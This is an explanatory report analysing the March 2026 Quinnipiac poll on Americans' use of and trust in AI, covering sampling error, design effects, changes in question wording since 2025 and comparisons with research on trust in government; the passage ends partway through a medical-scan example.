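# Rising AI use and low trust in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll

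## What the poll asked and what it found

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll, run by a private university in Connecticut, telephoned adults across the United States. It asked them, among other things, whether they had used artificial intelligence (AI) tools and how often they thought they could trust the information that AI generates. About half (51%) said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and 76% said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. The poll published these figures on March 30 in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes the wording of every question and the answers by age, sex, party, education and income.

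The interviewers described AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do." That is broader than what most people now mean by "AI tools," which is chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot that write an answer to whatever the user types. The question about use named no product, so respondents who only read the AI summaries above search results had to decide for themselves whether they had "used AI tools."

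### Who runs the poll and who pays for it

Quinnipiac University pays for the whole poll, which belongs to its Office of Marketing and Communications, according to the poll's *About* page. The poll began in 1988 as a marketing professor's class project and has covered the whole country since 2001. The pollsters worked on the AI questions with the university's School of Computing and Engineering and its School of Business, whose professors comment on the results in the release.

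No AI company, campaign or advocacy group paid for these questions. A marketing office wants attention for its university, which could push it toward lively topics and quotable contrasts, but it is harder to see why it would want Americans to trust AI more or less.

### How Quinnipiac took the poll

From Thursday, March 19 to Monday, March 23, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults as a sample of all American adults. It uses random digit dialing, which generates phone numbers at random instead of taking them from a directory, so unlisted numbers can be included. Live interviewers call both landlines and cell phones, mostly in the evening. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* page explains that they try an unanswered number at least three times and will conduct the interview in Spanish if the respondent prefers. Most interviews take place on cell phones, which accounted for 1,184 of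 1,316 interviews in a May 2026 survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Polling by phone matters more than usual when the subject is AI, because it can reach people without internet access. Online surveys can miss these people, who are also unlikely to have used a chatbot.

It cannot make them pick up, though, and some kinds of people answer more readily than others. Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of the interviews, each answer from that group counts double. Quinnipiac weights its samples to census figures for region, gender, age, education and race. In the May survey it also weighted to party identification, the 2024 presidential vote and the kinds of phone people have. It did not weight for AI use. If people who talk to strangers on the phone use AI less than others of the same age, education and politics, the weighting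 will not correct for that.

Quinnipiac's margin of error, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points for the full sample, covers only the error that comes from interviewing a random sample of adults instead of all of them. Pollsters normally use a 95% confidence level, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. At that level, if Quinnipiac repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3.3 points of the figure it would get by interviewing every adult in the same way.

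Quinnipiac's margin includes the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a poll's estimates. The formula is short:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of interviews, p is the percentage written as a fraction, and d is the design effect. With 1,397 interviews, p at one half and no design effect (d = 1), the margin would be 2.6 points. A margin of 3.3 points requires a d of about 1.6, which means the 1,397 weighted interviews are about as precise as 880 from a simple random sample that needed no weighting. The Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that polls that leave out the design effect overstate their precision.

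With the margin of error, the 51% who had used AI for research could be anywhere from about 48% to 54% of adults. The poll therefore cannot establish that a majority have done so, and "about half" is safer. The margin is widest at 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. For the 76% figure, it is about 2.8 points, giving a range of roughly 73% to 79%, so sampling error could not plausibly make a minority look like a majority that large.

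Chance in sampling, badly worded questions, and respondents who want to make a good impression can all shift a poll's result. AAPOR points out that nobody can quantify the total error.

### The two questions and their answers

In question 37 (Q37) of the poll, interviewers asked people whether they "have used AI tools for any of the following activities" and read out a list of eight. People could say yes to as many as they liked. In question 20 (Q20), interviewers asked how much of the time people thought they could "trust the information generated by AI" and offered four answers.

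| Question | Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Q37: have used AI tools for | Researching topics they are curious about | 51% |
| | Writing something for them | 28% |
| | School or work projects | 27% |
| | Analyzing data | 27% |
| | Creating images | 24% |
| | Medical advice | 20% |
| | Personal advice | 15% |
| | Companionship | 5% |
| | Never used AI tools (volunteered) | 27% |
| | Something else (volunteered) | 1% |
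| | Don't know or no answer | 4% |
| Q20: can trust AI-generated information | Almost all of the time | 3% |
| | Most of the time | 18% |
| | Only some of the time | 49% |
| | Hardly ever | 27% |
| | Don't know or no answer | 4% |

In this report, low trust means answering "only some of the time" or "hardly ever," which together make up the 76% in the headline. High trust means either of the other two answers, which total 21%. (The trust answers add up to 101% because of rounding.) Nearly two-thirds of the low-trust group chose "only some of the time."

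Research is by far the most common use on the list, at 51%. Interviewers asked about "researching topics you are curious about," which covers both a student's literature search and a question about why cats purr, so not everyone in that 51% is doing serious research with AI.

"Have used" sets no time limit or minimum, so the 51% can include someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never went back, as well as regular users. The March poll had no general question about how often people use AI, but Quinnipiac had asked one a year earlier. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 26% of adults said they used AI tools "rarely," and 46% of those people had used them for research. This group made up about 12% of all adults, or roughly a third of everyone who had used AI for research at the time. That share may well have changed since, but it gives some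 idea of how many light users a "have used" question can include.

The March poll asked employed people whether they were currently using AI to help them do their jobs, and 32% said yes.

"Never used" was a volunteered answer, meaning interviewers did not read it out but recorded it when a respondent offered it. People choose such answers more often when they are listed as options. Sparkman, Wells and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*, using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They showed some online respondents, but not others, answers such as "it depends" that interviewers had previously recorded only when people volunteered them. Respondents who saw these answers chose them more often on nearly every question, except mainly on questions about citizenship. Whether someone has ever used AI is closer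 to a fact like citizenship than to an opinion, so the effect may be small here. If there is an effect, the 27% figure for "never used" is too low.

About 69% of adults named at least one use, after subtracting the 27% who reported no use and the 4% who gave no answer. About 18% had used AI for something but not for research. The percentages for the eight activities add up to 197%, so people who named at least one activity named nearly three on average.

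Quinnipiac asked everyone Q20, including people who have never used AI, so the 76% covers American adults in general and not just AI users, who may feel differently. Some respondents must have been judging AI by what they had heard. Among those who said they knew "hardly anything" about AI, 44% thought they could hardly ever trust its information, compared with 25% of those who said they knew "a great deal."

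The release includes many crosstabs, tables that split the answers to one question by group or by the answers to another question. College graduates were more likely than other adults to have used AI for research (60% against 46%) and less likely to say they could hardly ever trust it (19% against 32%). Among Gen Z, the adults born from 1997 on, 63% had used AI for research, compared with 18% of the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945.

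Results for subgroups rest on fewer interviews, so their margins of error are wider. Quinnipiac gives a margin of 4.3 points for the 800 employed people in the sample. It published neither the number of interviews nor a margin for the generations. A group of 200 would have a margin of about 7 points in a simple random sample, and nearly 9 with a design effect like this poll's. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults is far too big to be due to chance, but the gap between Gen X (57%) and the younger Millennials (52%) could easily be.

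The AI questions began at question 16 of a longer interview, after questions on President Trump, the war with Iran and household finances. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War With Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) had reported the results of those earlier questions five days before, for registered voters only. Just before the trust question, interviewers asked how excited people were about AI, how concerned they were, and whether it was developing faster than they had expected. The question about concern might have made some respondents warier, but there is no way to check because everyone heard the questions in the same order.

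The poll also found that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In a later Quinnipiac University Poll survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 53% did.

### Use, trust and reliance

The best-known interpretation of the two results comes from the poll's release, in which Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking" and said that Americans were adopting AI "with deep hesitation, not deep trust." This goes a little beyond the data. Jaiswal said that 51% "say they use AI for research," but the poll asked whether they had ever done so. It also didn't ask users how hesitant they felt while using AI. Whether use and distrust contradict each other depends on what each term means.

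Researchers who study how people work with machines separate trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), following the automation researchers Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on an AI answer, whether or not the person says they trust it. Researchers can ask about trust in a survey, but to see reliance they have to observe what people do with the advice they get.

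One common measure is weight of advice. Suppose a person guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, an AI system says 20,000, and the person changes the guess to 15,000. The guess has moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A person who ignored the system would score 0, and one who adopted its number would score 1. Researchers can calculate the score without asking anyone about trust. The score doesn't measure whether following the advice was wise, so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice was correct, as a further thing to measure.

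Q20 is about trust and Q37 is about use, and neither is quite the same as reliance. A person who asked a chatbot about a medicine, disbelieved the reply and called a pharmacist has used AI for research without relying on it. Someone who copied the reply into a message to a sick friend has both used AI and relied on it. Both people would answer yes to Q37 and might answer "only some of the time" to Q20, and the poll has no question that would distinguish them. Trust helps shape the intention to rely on a system, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), but the decision to act on its answers also depends on other things, such as the wish to save time.

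## How much changed between 2025 and 2026

Quinnipiac had asked Americans about AI use and trust a year earlier, in a phone poll of 1,562 adults conducted between April 3 and 7, 2025. Of these, 16% said they used AI tools very often, 25% sometimes, 26% rarely and 33% never. Research was already the most common use, at 37%, ahead of school or work projects (24%), writing emails (18%), analyzing data (17%), creating images (16%) and having conversations with AI (13%). Only 4% thought they could trust AI-generated information almost all of the time, while 18% said most of the time, 51% only some of the time and 24% hardly ever.

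Between 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share with low trust in AI went from 75% to 76%. Chance could explain some of the differences between the two polls, as could the several changes to the questions.

### Testing a change between two waves

Both polls have sampling error, so the change between them is less certain than either figure alone. For example, the share of adults who expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives fell from 38% to 34%. That drop is larger than the 3.3-point margin of error printed in the March 2026 release, but the margin of error for the change is about 4.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

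The calculation starts from the standard error, which is the typical distance between a poll's estimate and the figure for all adults when chance in sampling is the only problem. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. For a single percentage:

standard error = √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

As before, d is the design effect, p is the percentage as a fraction and n is the number of interviews. For March 2026, d is about 1.6. For April 2025, d has to be inferred, because Quinnipiac reported a margin of 2.5 points that left out the design effect. This omission accounts for most of the gap between the two printed margins, so comparing them directly overstates how much more precise the 2025 poll was.

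The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) published a methods sheet for 1,407 registered voters interviewed on the same five days, apparently the registered voters among the same 1,562 adults. It lists a margin of error of 2.6 points without the design effect and 3.4 points with it. Squaring the ratio of these margins gives a design effect of about 1.7. If the full sample had the same design effect, its margin was about 3.2 points, close to the 3.3 points in 2026.

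For research use, the standard errors are:

April 2025: √(1.7 × 0.37 × 0.63 / 1,562) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

March 2026: √(1.6 × 0.51 × 0.49 / 1,397) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

Quinnipiac drew a fresh random sample each time, so the errors in the two waves are independent and will sometimes partly cancel. That is why the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two:

√(1.6² + 1.7²) = 2.3 points

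Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.5 points. The use of AI for research therefore rose by 14 points, plus or minus 4.5, which is too large a rise to plausibly be due to sampling chance. The same steps give the margins for the other answers.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for research | 37% | 51% | +14 | 4.5 |
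| Used AI for analyzing data | 17% | 27% | +10 | 3.8 |
| Used AI for creating images | 16% | 24% | +8 | 3.7 |
| Used AI for school or work projects | 24% | 27% | +3 | 4.0 |
| Never used AI | 33% | 27% | −6 | 4.2 |
| Can hardly ever trust AI information | 24% | 27% | +3 | 4.0 |
| Low trust | 75% | 76% | +1 | 4.0 |
| High trust | 22% | 21% | −1 | 3.8 |

The increases in AI use for research, data analysis and images are well beyond what chance would explain. The fall in "never used" is also beyond chance, but less clearly. The changes in use for school or work projects and in all three measures of trust could be due to chance. Without the design effect, the margin of error for "hardly ever" would be 3.1 points, and the 3-point rise would fall just short of significance.

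Quinnipiac rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so each change in the table could be off by as much as one percentage point. An error of that size would not alter any of these conclusions.

Research use also rose in every group in the release. It rose 12 points among Republicans, 14 among Democrats and 13 among independents. By generation, it rose 21 points for Gen Z, 16 for Gen X, 11 for Baby Boomers, 9 for Millennials and 4 for the Silent Generation. The samples are too small to conclude that the youngest adults led the increase. If Quinnipiac interviewed 250 people from a generation in each wave, the margin of error for that generation's change would be about 11 points, and the margin for comparing two generations' changes would be wider.

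### What changed in the questions

The formula assumes that interviewers asked the same thing both times. For research use they didn't quite.

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll interviewers first asked how often people used "AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot," with "never" as the last of four answers. They then read a list of six activities to everyone who had not answered "never." In March 2026, the poll dropped the frequency question and read a list of eight activities to the whole sample, recording "never used" only if the respondent volunteered it.

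A trend table from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) hides this difference, since it labels "never use" as volunteered in both years. (It also puts employment in March 2026 at 67%, where the release has 63%, so it is worth checking its figures against the release before citing them.)

The 2025 filter probably kept some people out of the research figure. "How frequently would you say you use them" asks about present use, so someone who had tried ChatGPT twice in 2023 and lost interest could reasonably answer "never" and would not have heard the list. In 2026 the same person would have heard it and could truthfully say yes to research. This difference makes the rise look bigger than it was.

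Naming products could have raised or lowered the 2025 figure. The names may have reminded some people that they had used such a tool, but they may also have led people to leave out anything that wasn't a chatbot, such as the AI summaries in search results. In 2026, respondents answered about twenty questions on AI before reaching the list, compared with only four in 2025. Those questions covered subjects such as medical scans, fake videos and political ads, and may have given respondents a broader idea of what counted.

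The 2025 poll offered "never" as an answer, while the 2026 poll left people to volunteer it. This change would tend to lower the 2026 figure, if the pattern that Sparkman and colleagues found for opinion questions applies here. A respondent who had never used AI, said no to all eight activities and added nothing would most likely have been among the 4% recorded as "don't know or no answer." If all of that 4% had never used AI, the 2026 figure would be 31%, and the fall from 33% would be only 2 points, well within chance. The fall in "never used" is therefore less certain than it looks, even though it passes the statistical test.

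"Don't know or no answer" was much higher in 2025, at 11%. These people had just said they used AI at least rarely, but they named no activity. Nearly two-thirds of them had said they used it "rarely." Some may not have remembered what they had used it for. Others may have used it for things missing from the 2025 list, which didn't include advice or any writing except emails. The 2026 list included "writing something for you," medical advice, personal advice and companionship, and the share who volunteered "something else" fell from 3% to 1%.

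The new list should have had less effect on the research figure, because "Researching topics you are curious about" came first with the same wording in both years, and people could pick as many activities as they liked. "Writing emails" (18%) and "writing something for you" (28%) are different questions, so Quinnipiac is right not to present them as a trend.

Quinnipiac's questions about work show how much wording can matter. In 2025 it asked employed people how often they used AI tools to help them do their work, and 7% said very often, 20% sometimes, 25% rarely and 47% never. In 2026 it asked whether they were using AI to help them do their job, and 32% said yes. It is more likely that many people who rarely use AI at work answered no to the yes-or-no question than that use at work fell from 52% to 32%, since every other kind of use held steady or grew over the same year.

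### Language and weighting

The April 2025 poll was conducted only in English, according to its methods sheet. The Quinnipiac University Poll also offered interviews in Spanish in May 2026, and probably in March 2026 too. This change probably had little effect on the totals. In a national health poll taken in February and March by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, 75 of 1,343 interviews were in Spanish, or about 6%. If Quinnipiac's March poll had the same share of Spanish interviews, and those respondents differed from everyone else by as much as 30 points on using AI for research, including them would move the total by less than 2 points. Quinnipiac does not break its results down by language, so the direction of any effect is unknown.

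The weighting may have changed too. In April 2025 Quinnipiac weighted its sample by demographics and by the kinds of phone people have. According to its general methods page, it may also weight by party identification and past presidential votes, as it did in May 2026. If it did so in March 2026, the party weights would have made little difference to the share using AI for research, because that share hardly differed by party in 2025. It was 35% for Republicans, 36% for Democrats and 40% for independents, so shifting a tenth of the sample from one of these groups to another would change the total by half a point at most.

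### How much of the rise could come from the new format

Both polls asked about school or work projects in the same words, and people had less reason to take up AI for these. If the 2026 format had made respondents readier to say yes to everything, this use should have jumped too, but it rose by only 3 points. That is some reassurance, but not much, because the people the 2025 filter left out were probably occasional users, who are more likely to have asked a chatbot about something interesting than to have used it for a work project.

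In a bad case, nobody took up AI between the two waves, the new format caused the entire 6-point fall in "never used", and all of those people had already used AI for research before April 2025. The true figure for 2025 would then be 43% instead of 37%, and the rise would be 8 points, which is still more than chance would explain.

For the rise to disappear, the 7-point drop in "don't know" would also have to consist entirely of people who had used AI for research by April 2025 but did not say so when the interviewer read out that activity. There may be a few such people, but 7% of adults is hard to believe.

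Most of the differences in format make the rise look larger, so 14 points is more likely to be too high than too low. But a substantial part of the rise must be real.

### New users and new uses

More people could have used AI for research because more people used AI, or because those who used it had turned to research more. The poll's figures allow a rough split:

share who used AI for research = share who used AI × share of those users who did research with it

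If everyone who did not say "never" counts as a user, 67% of adults used AI in 2025 and 73% did in 2026. The share of these users who had done research with AI rose from 55% (37 out of 67) to 70% (51 out of 73).

If the number of users had grown and nothing else had changed, research use would have reached 55% of 73%, which is 40% of adults. More users therefore account for about 3 of the 14 points, and more research among users for the other 11. (Doing the sum in the opposite order, with the change in research first, gives 4 and 10.)

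This split depends on how people who gave no answer are counted. If they are not counted as users in either year, users make up 56% of adults in 2025 and 69% in 2026. Growth in users then explains about 9 points and more research among users only 5, which nearly reverses the result. But there is good reason to count them as users, as the original split does, because the 11% who named no activity in 2025 had all said one question earlier that they used AI. The 4% who named none in 2026 had not been asked whether they used AI, and some may never have done so. Counting the 2025 group as users and the 2026 group as non-users lowers the contribution of new users to about 1 point, even less than in the original split.

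The split is arithmetic and does not follow individuals, because Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time. Some 2026 users are newcomers who may have gone straight to research. But if the 6-point growth in users is taken at face value, newcomers could account for at most 6 points of the increase in research use, and the other 8 would have to come from people who were already using AI for something else.

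By the same calculation, use for school or work projects barely changed, from 36% of users in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Data analysis rose from 25% of users to 37%, and creating images from 24% to 33%. People who already had the tools seem to have found more uses for them, and research gained the most.

A "have used" figure includes people who have since stopped, so it can easily rise but is unlikely to fall much. At face value, the 14-point increase means that about one adult in seven used AI for research for the first time in the year between the two polls. It doesn't measure how many of them kept doing so.

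### Trust stayed flat

In both polls, interviewers asked everyone the trust question with the same wording and the same four answer choices. This makes the comparison between years much more reliable for trust than for AI use.

The share of respondents with low trust in AI went from 75% to 76%. The margin of error for the change is 4 points, so the true movement could be anything from a 3-point fall to a 5-point rise. There is no evidence that trust changed, though it may have.

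Combining two answers can hide a shift between them, and "hardly ever" did gain 3 points while "only some of the time" lost 2. If all four answers are scored from 1 for "hardly ever" to 4 for "almost all of the time", the average among people who answered fell from 2.02 to 1.97. The margin of error for that change is about 0.07, so it could also be due to chance.

The one difference between the waves is that interviewers in 2026 asked about excitement, concern and pace before the trust question. In 2025 they had asked only how much people knew about AI before it. If the added questions made respondents warier, the 2026 figure for low trust is slightly too high, and trust may even have risen a little.

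Some groups changed more than the full sample did. Among adults who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, high trust dropped from 39% to 25%. Each wave had fewer than 200 such people, so the margin of error for the change is about 12 points, and the drop only just exceeds it. The release covers around twenty groups, and with that many comparisons at a 95% confidence level, about one would exceed its margin by chance. The drop is therefore weak evidence of a real change until another wave shows it too.

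Other opinions did get clearly worse. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, mostly because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Quinnipiac was fair to write in its headline that AI use had increased "while views on it sour," and it described trust as "largely unchanged" in the release.

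The poll found almost no change in trust in AI's information, despite the title of The Decoder's news article about it, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The article's opening also says that use is climbing fast but "skepticism is growing even faster." The poll doesn't support this whether skepticism means distrust of AI's information, which barely moved, or expecting harm in daily life, which rose by 11 points while research use rose by 14. Further down, the article reports the trust results correctly, under a subheading that reads "trust stays flat," and calls the figures "virtually unchanged."

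Trust in AI hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 polls, even though many more people had used AI for research. One might have expected trust to grow as use spread, because in the 2025 wave people who used AI often trusted it more than those who didn't. The university's own experts interpreted the similar trust figures differently. In 2025 Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, found it "reassuring" that most Americans had low trust, because it suggested "a healthy amount of skepticism" when they used AI for research. A year later, with use up and trust still low, his colleague Jaiswal saw a striking contradiction.

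## What the trust question measures

O'Neill and Jaiswal could interpret nearly identical figures so differently partly because about half of the respondents chose "only some of the time," an answer that either a careful or a suspicious user of AI could give.

### What respondents had to judge

Interviewers did not name a product or topic when they asked about trust, and their description of AI had included "creating text, images, and making decisions." A respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot's recipe, a fake photo on Facebook or a bank's decision on a loan.

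In a review of research on political trust, Citrin and Stoker describe trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B to do X. In the Quinnipiac question, B is every AI system and X is every kind of information. Someone who trusts a chatbot on recipes but not on drug doses has to blend the two opinions into one answer. Two people who agree about every AI tool can therefore answer differently if one thinks of the things they usually ask about and the other thinks of the worst mistake they have heard of.

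### What "only some of the time" can mean

Whether people can trust information from AI depends both on how often it is right and on whether they can tell when it is wrong. Someone who answers "only some of the time" may therefore not think AI is often wrong, even though the question, taken literally, asks for an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gets nine answers in ten right, and the wrong ones look just like the right ones. A user who knows this might still say she can trust it only some of the time, because she has to look up anything important, even though her estimate of its accuracy would fit "most of the time."

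Others may simply dislike AI. A person who resents it for threatening jobs might give a low answer without thinking about accuracy at all.

The Quinnipiac University Poll has some indirect evidence on dislike, because it also asked how concerned and how excited people were about AI.

| Group (March 2026) | Very concerned about AI | Not excited at all | Can hardly ever trust its information |
|---|---|---|---|
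| Democrats | 49% | 37% | 28% |
| Republicans | 28% | 33% | 29% |
| College graduates | 39% | 24% | 19% |
| No college degree | 38% | 38% | 32% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 40% | 38% | 36% |
| Know "a great deal" about AI | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| Know "hardly anything" about AI | 31% | 54% | 44% |

Greater concern about AI did not go with greater distrust of its information. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, but about equally likely to say they could hardly ever trust AI's information. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most worried group in the table and among the less distrustful. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life also rose by 11 points in a year, while trust barely changed.

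When two groups differ clearly in either excitement about AI or trust in it, the less excited group is also the less trusting one. These are group totals, so they don't prove that the same people gave both answers, and people who never use AI may be both unexcited and distrustful because they don't use it. Still, some people who answered "hardly ever" were probably expressing a lack of interest in AI more than judging how often it is wrong.

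To separate the three meanings, a pollster would have to ask more questions, such as how many out of ten AI answers people expect to be correct and how often they check the answers.

### Caution and near-total distrust

In the poll, 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever." Adding the two is a reasonable way to summarize low trust, but the total can hide differences between groups. Among college graduates, 58% said "only some of the time" and 19% said "hardly ever," a total of 77%. Among other adults, the figures were 44% and 32%, a total of 76%. Low trust was about equally common in both groups, but adults without a degree were much more likely to say "hardly ever."

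The 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll also split the trust answers by how often people used AI tools. Of those who used them very often, 7% said they could hardly ever trust the information, compared with 13% of those who used them sometimes, 22% of those who used them rarely and 42% of those who never did. The share who answered "only some of the time" rose from 48% among those who used the tools very often to 61% among those who used them sometimes, then fell to 55% among those who used them rarely and 42% among those who never did.

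Nearly half of the heaviest users are unlikely to have spent so much time with a source they thought was mostly useless, so for many of them "only some of the time" probably meant caution. "Hardly ever" more plausibly means real distrust, especially among people who avoid AI. Anyone citing the 76% should also give the 49% who answered "only some of the time" and the 27% who answered "hardly ever".

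### The same question about government

Political scientists have argued for decades over a very similar question, which the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters, first asked in 1958. The question reads "how much of the time do you think you can trust the government in ..." and is almost the same as Quinnipiac's up to the word "trust." Interviewers offer "just about always," "most of the time" and "only some of the time," and record "never" if a respondent volunteers it.

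The Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that in September 2025, 2% of Americans said they trusted the government "just about always" and 15% "most of the time." The 17% total is one of the lowest ever, down from 73% in 1958. The 21% for AI in the Quinnipiac poll looks slightly better. Pew now asks its question online, while Quinnipiac polls by phone. This difference probably matters little, because Pew got almost the same result from both methods when it compared them (20% high trust in each).

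It is unclear from 2026 polls whether Americans trust AI or the federal government more. Napolitan News Service (2026) asks registered voters how often they trust the federal government "to do the right thing," with four answer choices close to Quinnipiac's. In its March 16–17 survey, just before Quinnipiac's, 29% chose one of the two high answers and 68% one of the two low ones. By May, those shares were 24% and 74%. In October, Gallup's *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows on different questions about the government's handling of domestic and international problems.

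An AP-NORC survey (2026) is closer in subject because it asked about information. It found that 44% of adults trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. But Quinnipiac asked how often people trust AI, not how much, so we can't tell from its 21% and this 44% which is trusted more.

### Alienation or routine cynicism

In *Political Issues and Trust in Government* (1974), Arthur Miller linked the fall in trust between 1964 and 1970 to people's reactions to racial integration and the Vietnam War. He treated low-trust answers as a sign of serious discontent. In *Comment* (1974), a reply in the same journal, Jack Citrin argued that people could give these answers without being hostile to the political system. He called the cynical answers "hardly extreme," in a passage quoted by Cook and Gronke in *The Skeptical American* (2004).

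Citrin thought the cynics were a mixture. According to *The Partisan Trust Gap* (Sances, 2011), he considered some "ritualistic" because they gave cynical answers to follow a social norm of skepticism, some "partisan" because they disliked whoever was in office, and some "alienated" from government itself. Citrin couldn't determine how many there were of each, but he showed that Democrats trusted the government more under President Johnson and Republicans more once President Nixon took over, as one would expect if many cynics were partisan.

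Miller disagreed in his *Rejoinder to "Comment" by Jack Citrin* (1974), pointing out that the share of people who didn't trust the government most of the time had risen from 22% in 1958 to 45% in 1972, and that turnout in the 1972 presidential election was the lowest since 1948. He also accused Citrin of ignoring a strong correlation between political trust and people's answers to a question about changing the form of government.

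Much of the later evidence supports Citrin's view of the low answers. Cook and Gronke interviewed 1,059 adults by phone in the spring of 2002. They asked the usual question and also asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (very strong distrust, expecting the government to do the wrong thing) to 10 (very strong trust that it would do the right thing), with 5 meaning neither. On the usual question, 54% gave a low answer. On the scale, only 23% chose a number below 5, while 28% chose 5. Even if everyone below 5 gave a low answer to the usual question, more than half of the people who gave low answers did not actively distrust the government.

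Voting behavior supports this too. Gershtenson, Ladewig and Plane (2013), in *Political Trust and the Health of Democracy in the United States*, pooled ANES surveys from 1958 to 2008. In presidential election years, 73.8% of people who trusted the government "only some of the time" said they had voted, close to the 77.5% of those who trusted it "most of the time." Among those who volunteered "never," 62.5% said they had voted. People's stated cynicism may also be only part of their attitude. *My Trust in Government Is Implicit* concluded that most Americans automatically trust the government, alongside the negative view they express when asked.

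This evidence does not prove Miller wrong about today. Cook and Gronke's survey came only six months after the September 11 attacks, though they argue that trust had already returned to its earlier level. Citrin and Stoker find it plausible that active distrust of government has grown since, but say there is too little research to tell.

People who say they trust AI "only some of the time" are not necessarily hostile to it. Their answer may also be partly ritual. Saying that they trust AI most of the time could sound gullible, so people might give the more skeptical answer regardless of what they do in practice. The Quinnipiac poll can't show whether this happens.

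Trust in AI has not split by party the way trust in government has, at least so far. In Bell's figures, high trust in government fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency changed hands. In Quinnipiac's March poll, high trust in AI's information was 19% among Republicans, 20% among Democrats and 21% among independents.

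The two questions also concern different kinds of trust. Trusting a government to do "what is right" involves judging its motives as well as its competence. People have to live with what a government does even if they distrust it, but they can ignore a chatbot or check what it told them.

Finally, Quinnipiac's interviewers read out "hardly ever" as an option, while ANES respondents with no trust at all had to volunteer "never," and only 2% to 3% did. "Only some of the time" therefore included nearly all distrustful respondents on the government question, whereas many distrustful respondents to the AI question chose "hardly ever." Citrin's defense of low answers applies well to the 49% who told Quinnipiac "only some of the time" and less well to the 27% who said "hardly ever."

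### What people make of "some" and "most"

"Most of the time" must mean more than half the time. "Only some of the time" could mean anything from a tenth of the time to nearly half, and Quinnipiac offered no option in between for people who thought AI was trustworthy about half the time. The word "only" also makes the answer sound like a criticism. Gershtenson and colleagues think the same answer to the government question also lumps fairly trusting people together with untrusting ones.

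Cook and Gronke could see this mixing directly because the same people had answered in words and in numbers. More trusting words generally went with higher numbers. But the people who gave the least trusting answer in words placed themselves anywhere on the number scale from active distrust to the midpoint, which meant neither trusting nor distrusting the government.

In 2008 and 2012, the ANES gave some respondents the old government question and others a new one that added "about half of the time" and an explicit "never" as answer choices. About 6–7% fewer people gave a trusting answer to the new version. Citrin and Stoker think this was probably because of the explicit "never" and people's tendency to pick a middle option. But the new question also asked about making decisions "in a fair way" instead of doing what is right, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the answer choices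 from the effect of the wording.

If Quinnipiac had offered "about half of the time," some people would probably have chosen it instead of "most of the time," and others instead of "only some of the time." The high-trust share would then have been lower than 21%. The low-trust share would also have been lower than it was, unless the pollsters counted the new answer as low trust.

Results also depend on the lowest answer offered. Pacific Standard's *Can the United States Government Ever Be Trusted?* reports that only one or two percent of respondents volunteered "never" in the ANES, but that over half of Republicans chose it once interviewers read it out. Most of these people would presumably have said "only some of the time" before. Adding a very negative answer can therefore change the split between caution and distrust much more than it changes the total for low trust. Quinnipiac's 76%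 is probably less sensitive to the choice of answers than its split into 49% and 27%, though the split is more informative.

Asking for a number avoids some of these problems. *An Alternative Measure of Political Trust* compared the standard ANES question with a 2006 pilot version that asked for a percentage. The percentage version better predicted people's policy attitudes, but neither version predicted whether they voted or for whom.

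### The medical-scan question

Later in the March interview, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. It then asked whether they would prefer to rely on information solely from the AI, solely from a human, or from a combination of the two. The combination was chosen by 81%, while 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI.

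In the Quinnipiac University Poll release, O'Neill said this wish for a human "second opinion" reflected "the lack of trust in AI that we see throughout the poll." But a patient can accept that the AI is more accurate and still want both an AI and a human reader, because together they may catch more than either would alone.

Suppose the AI misses 5 tumors in 100 and a radiologist misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of tumors that both miss is:

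0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

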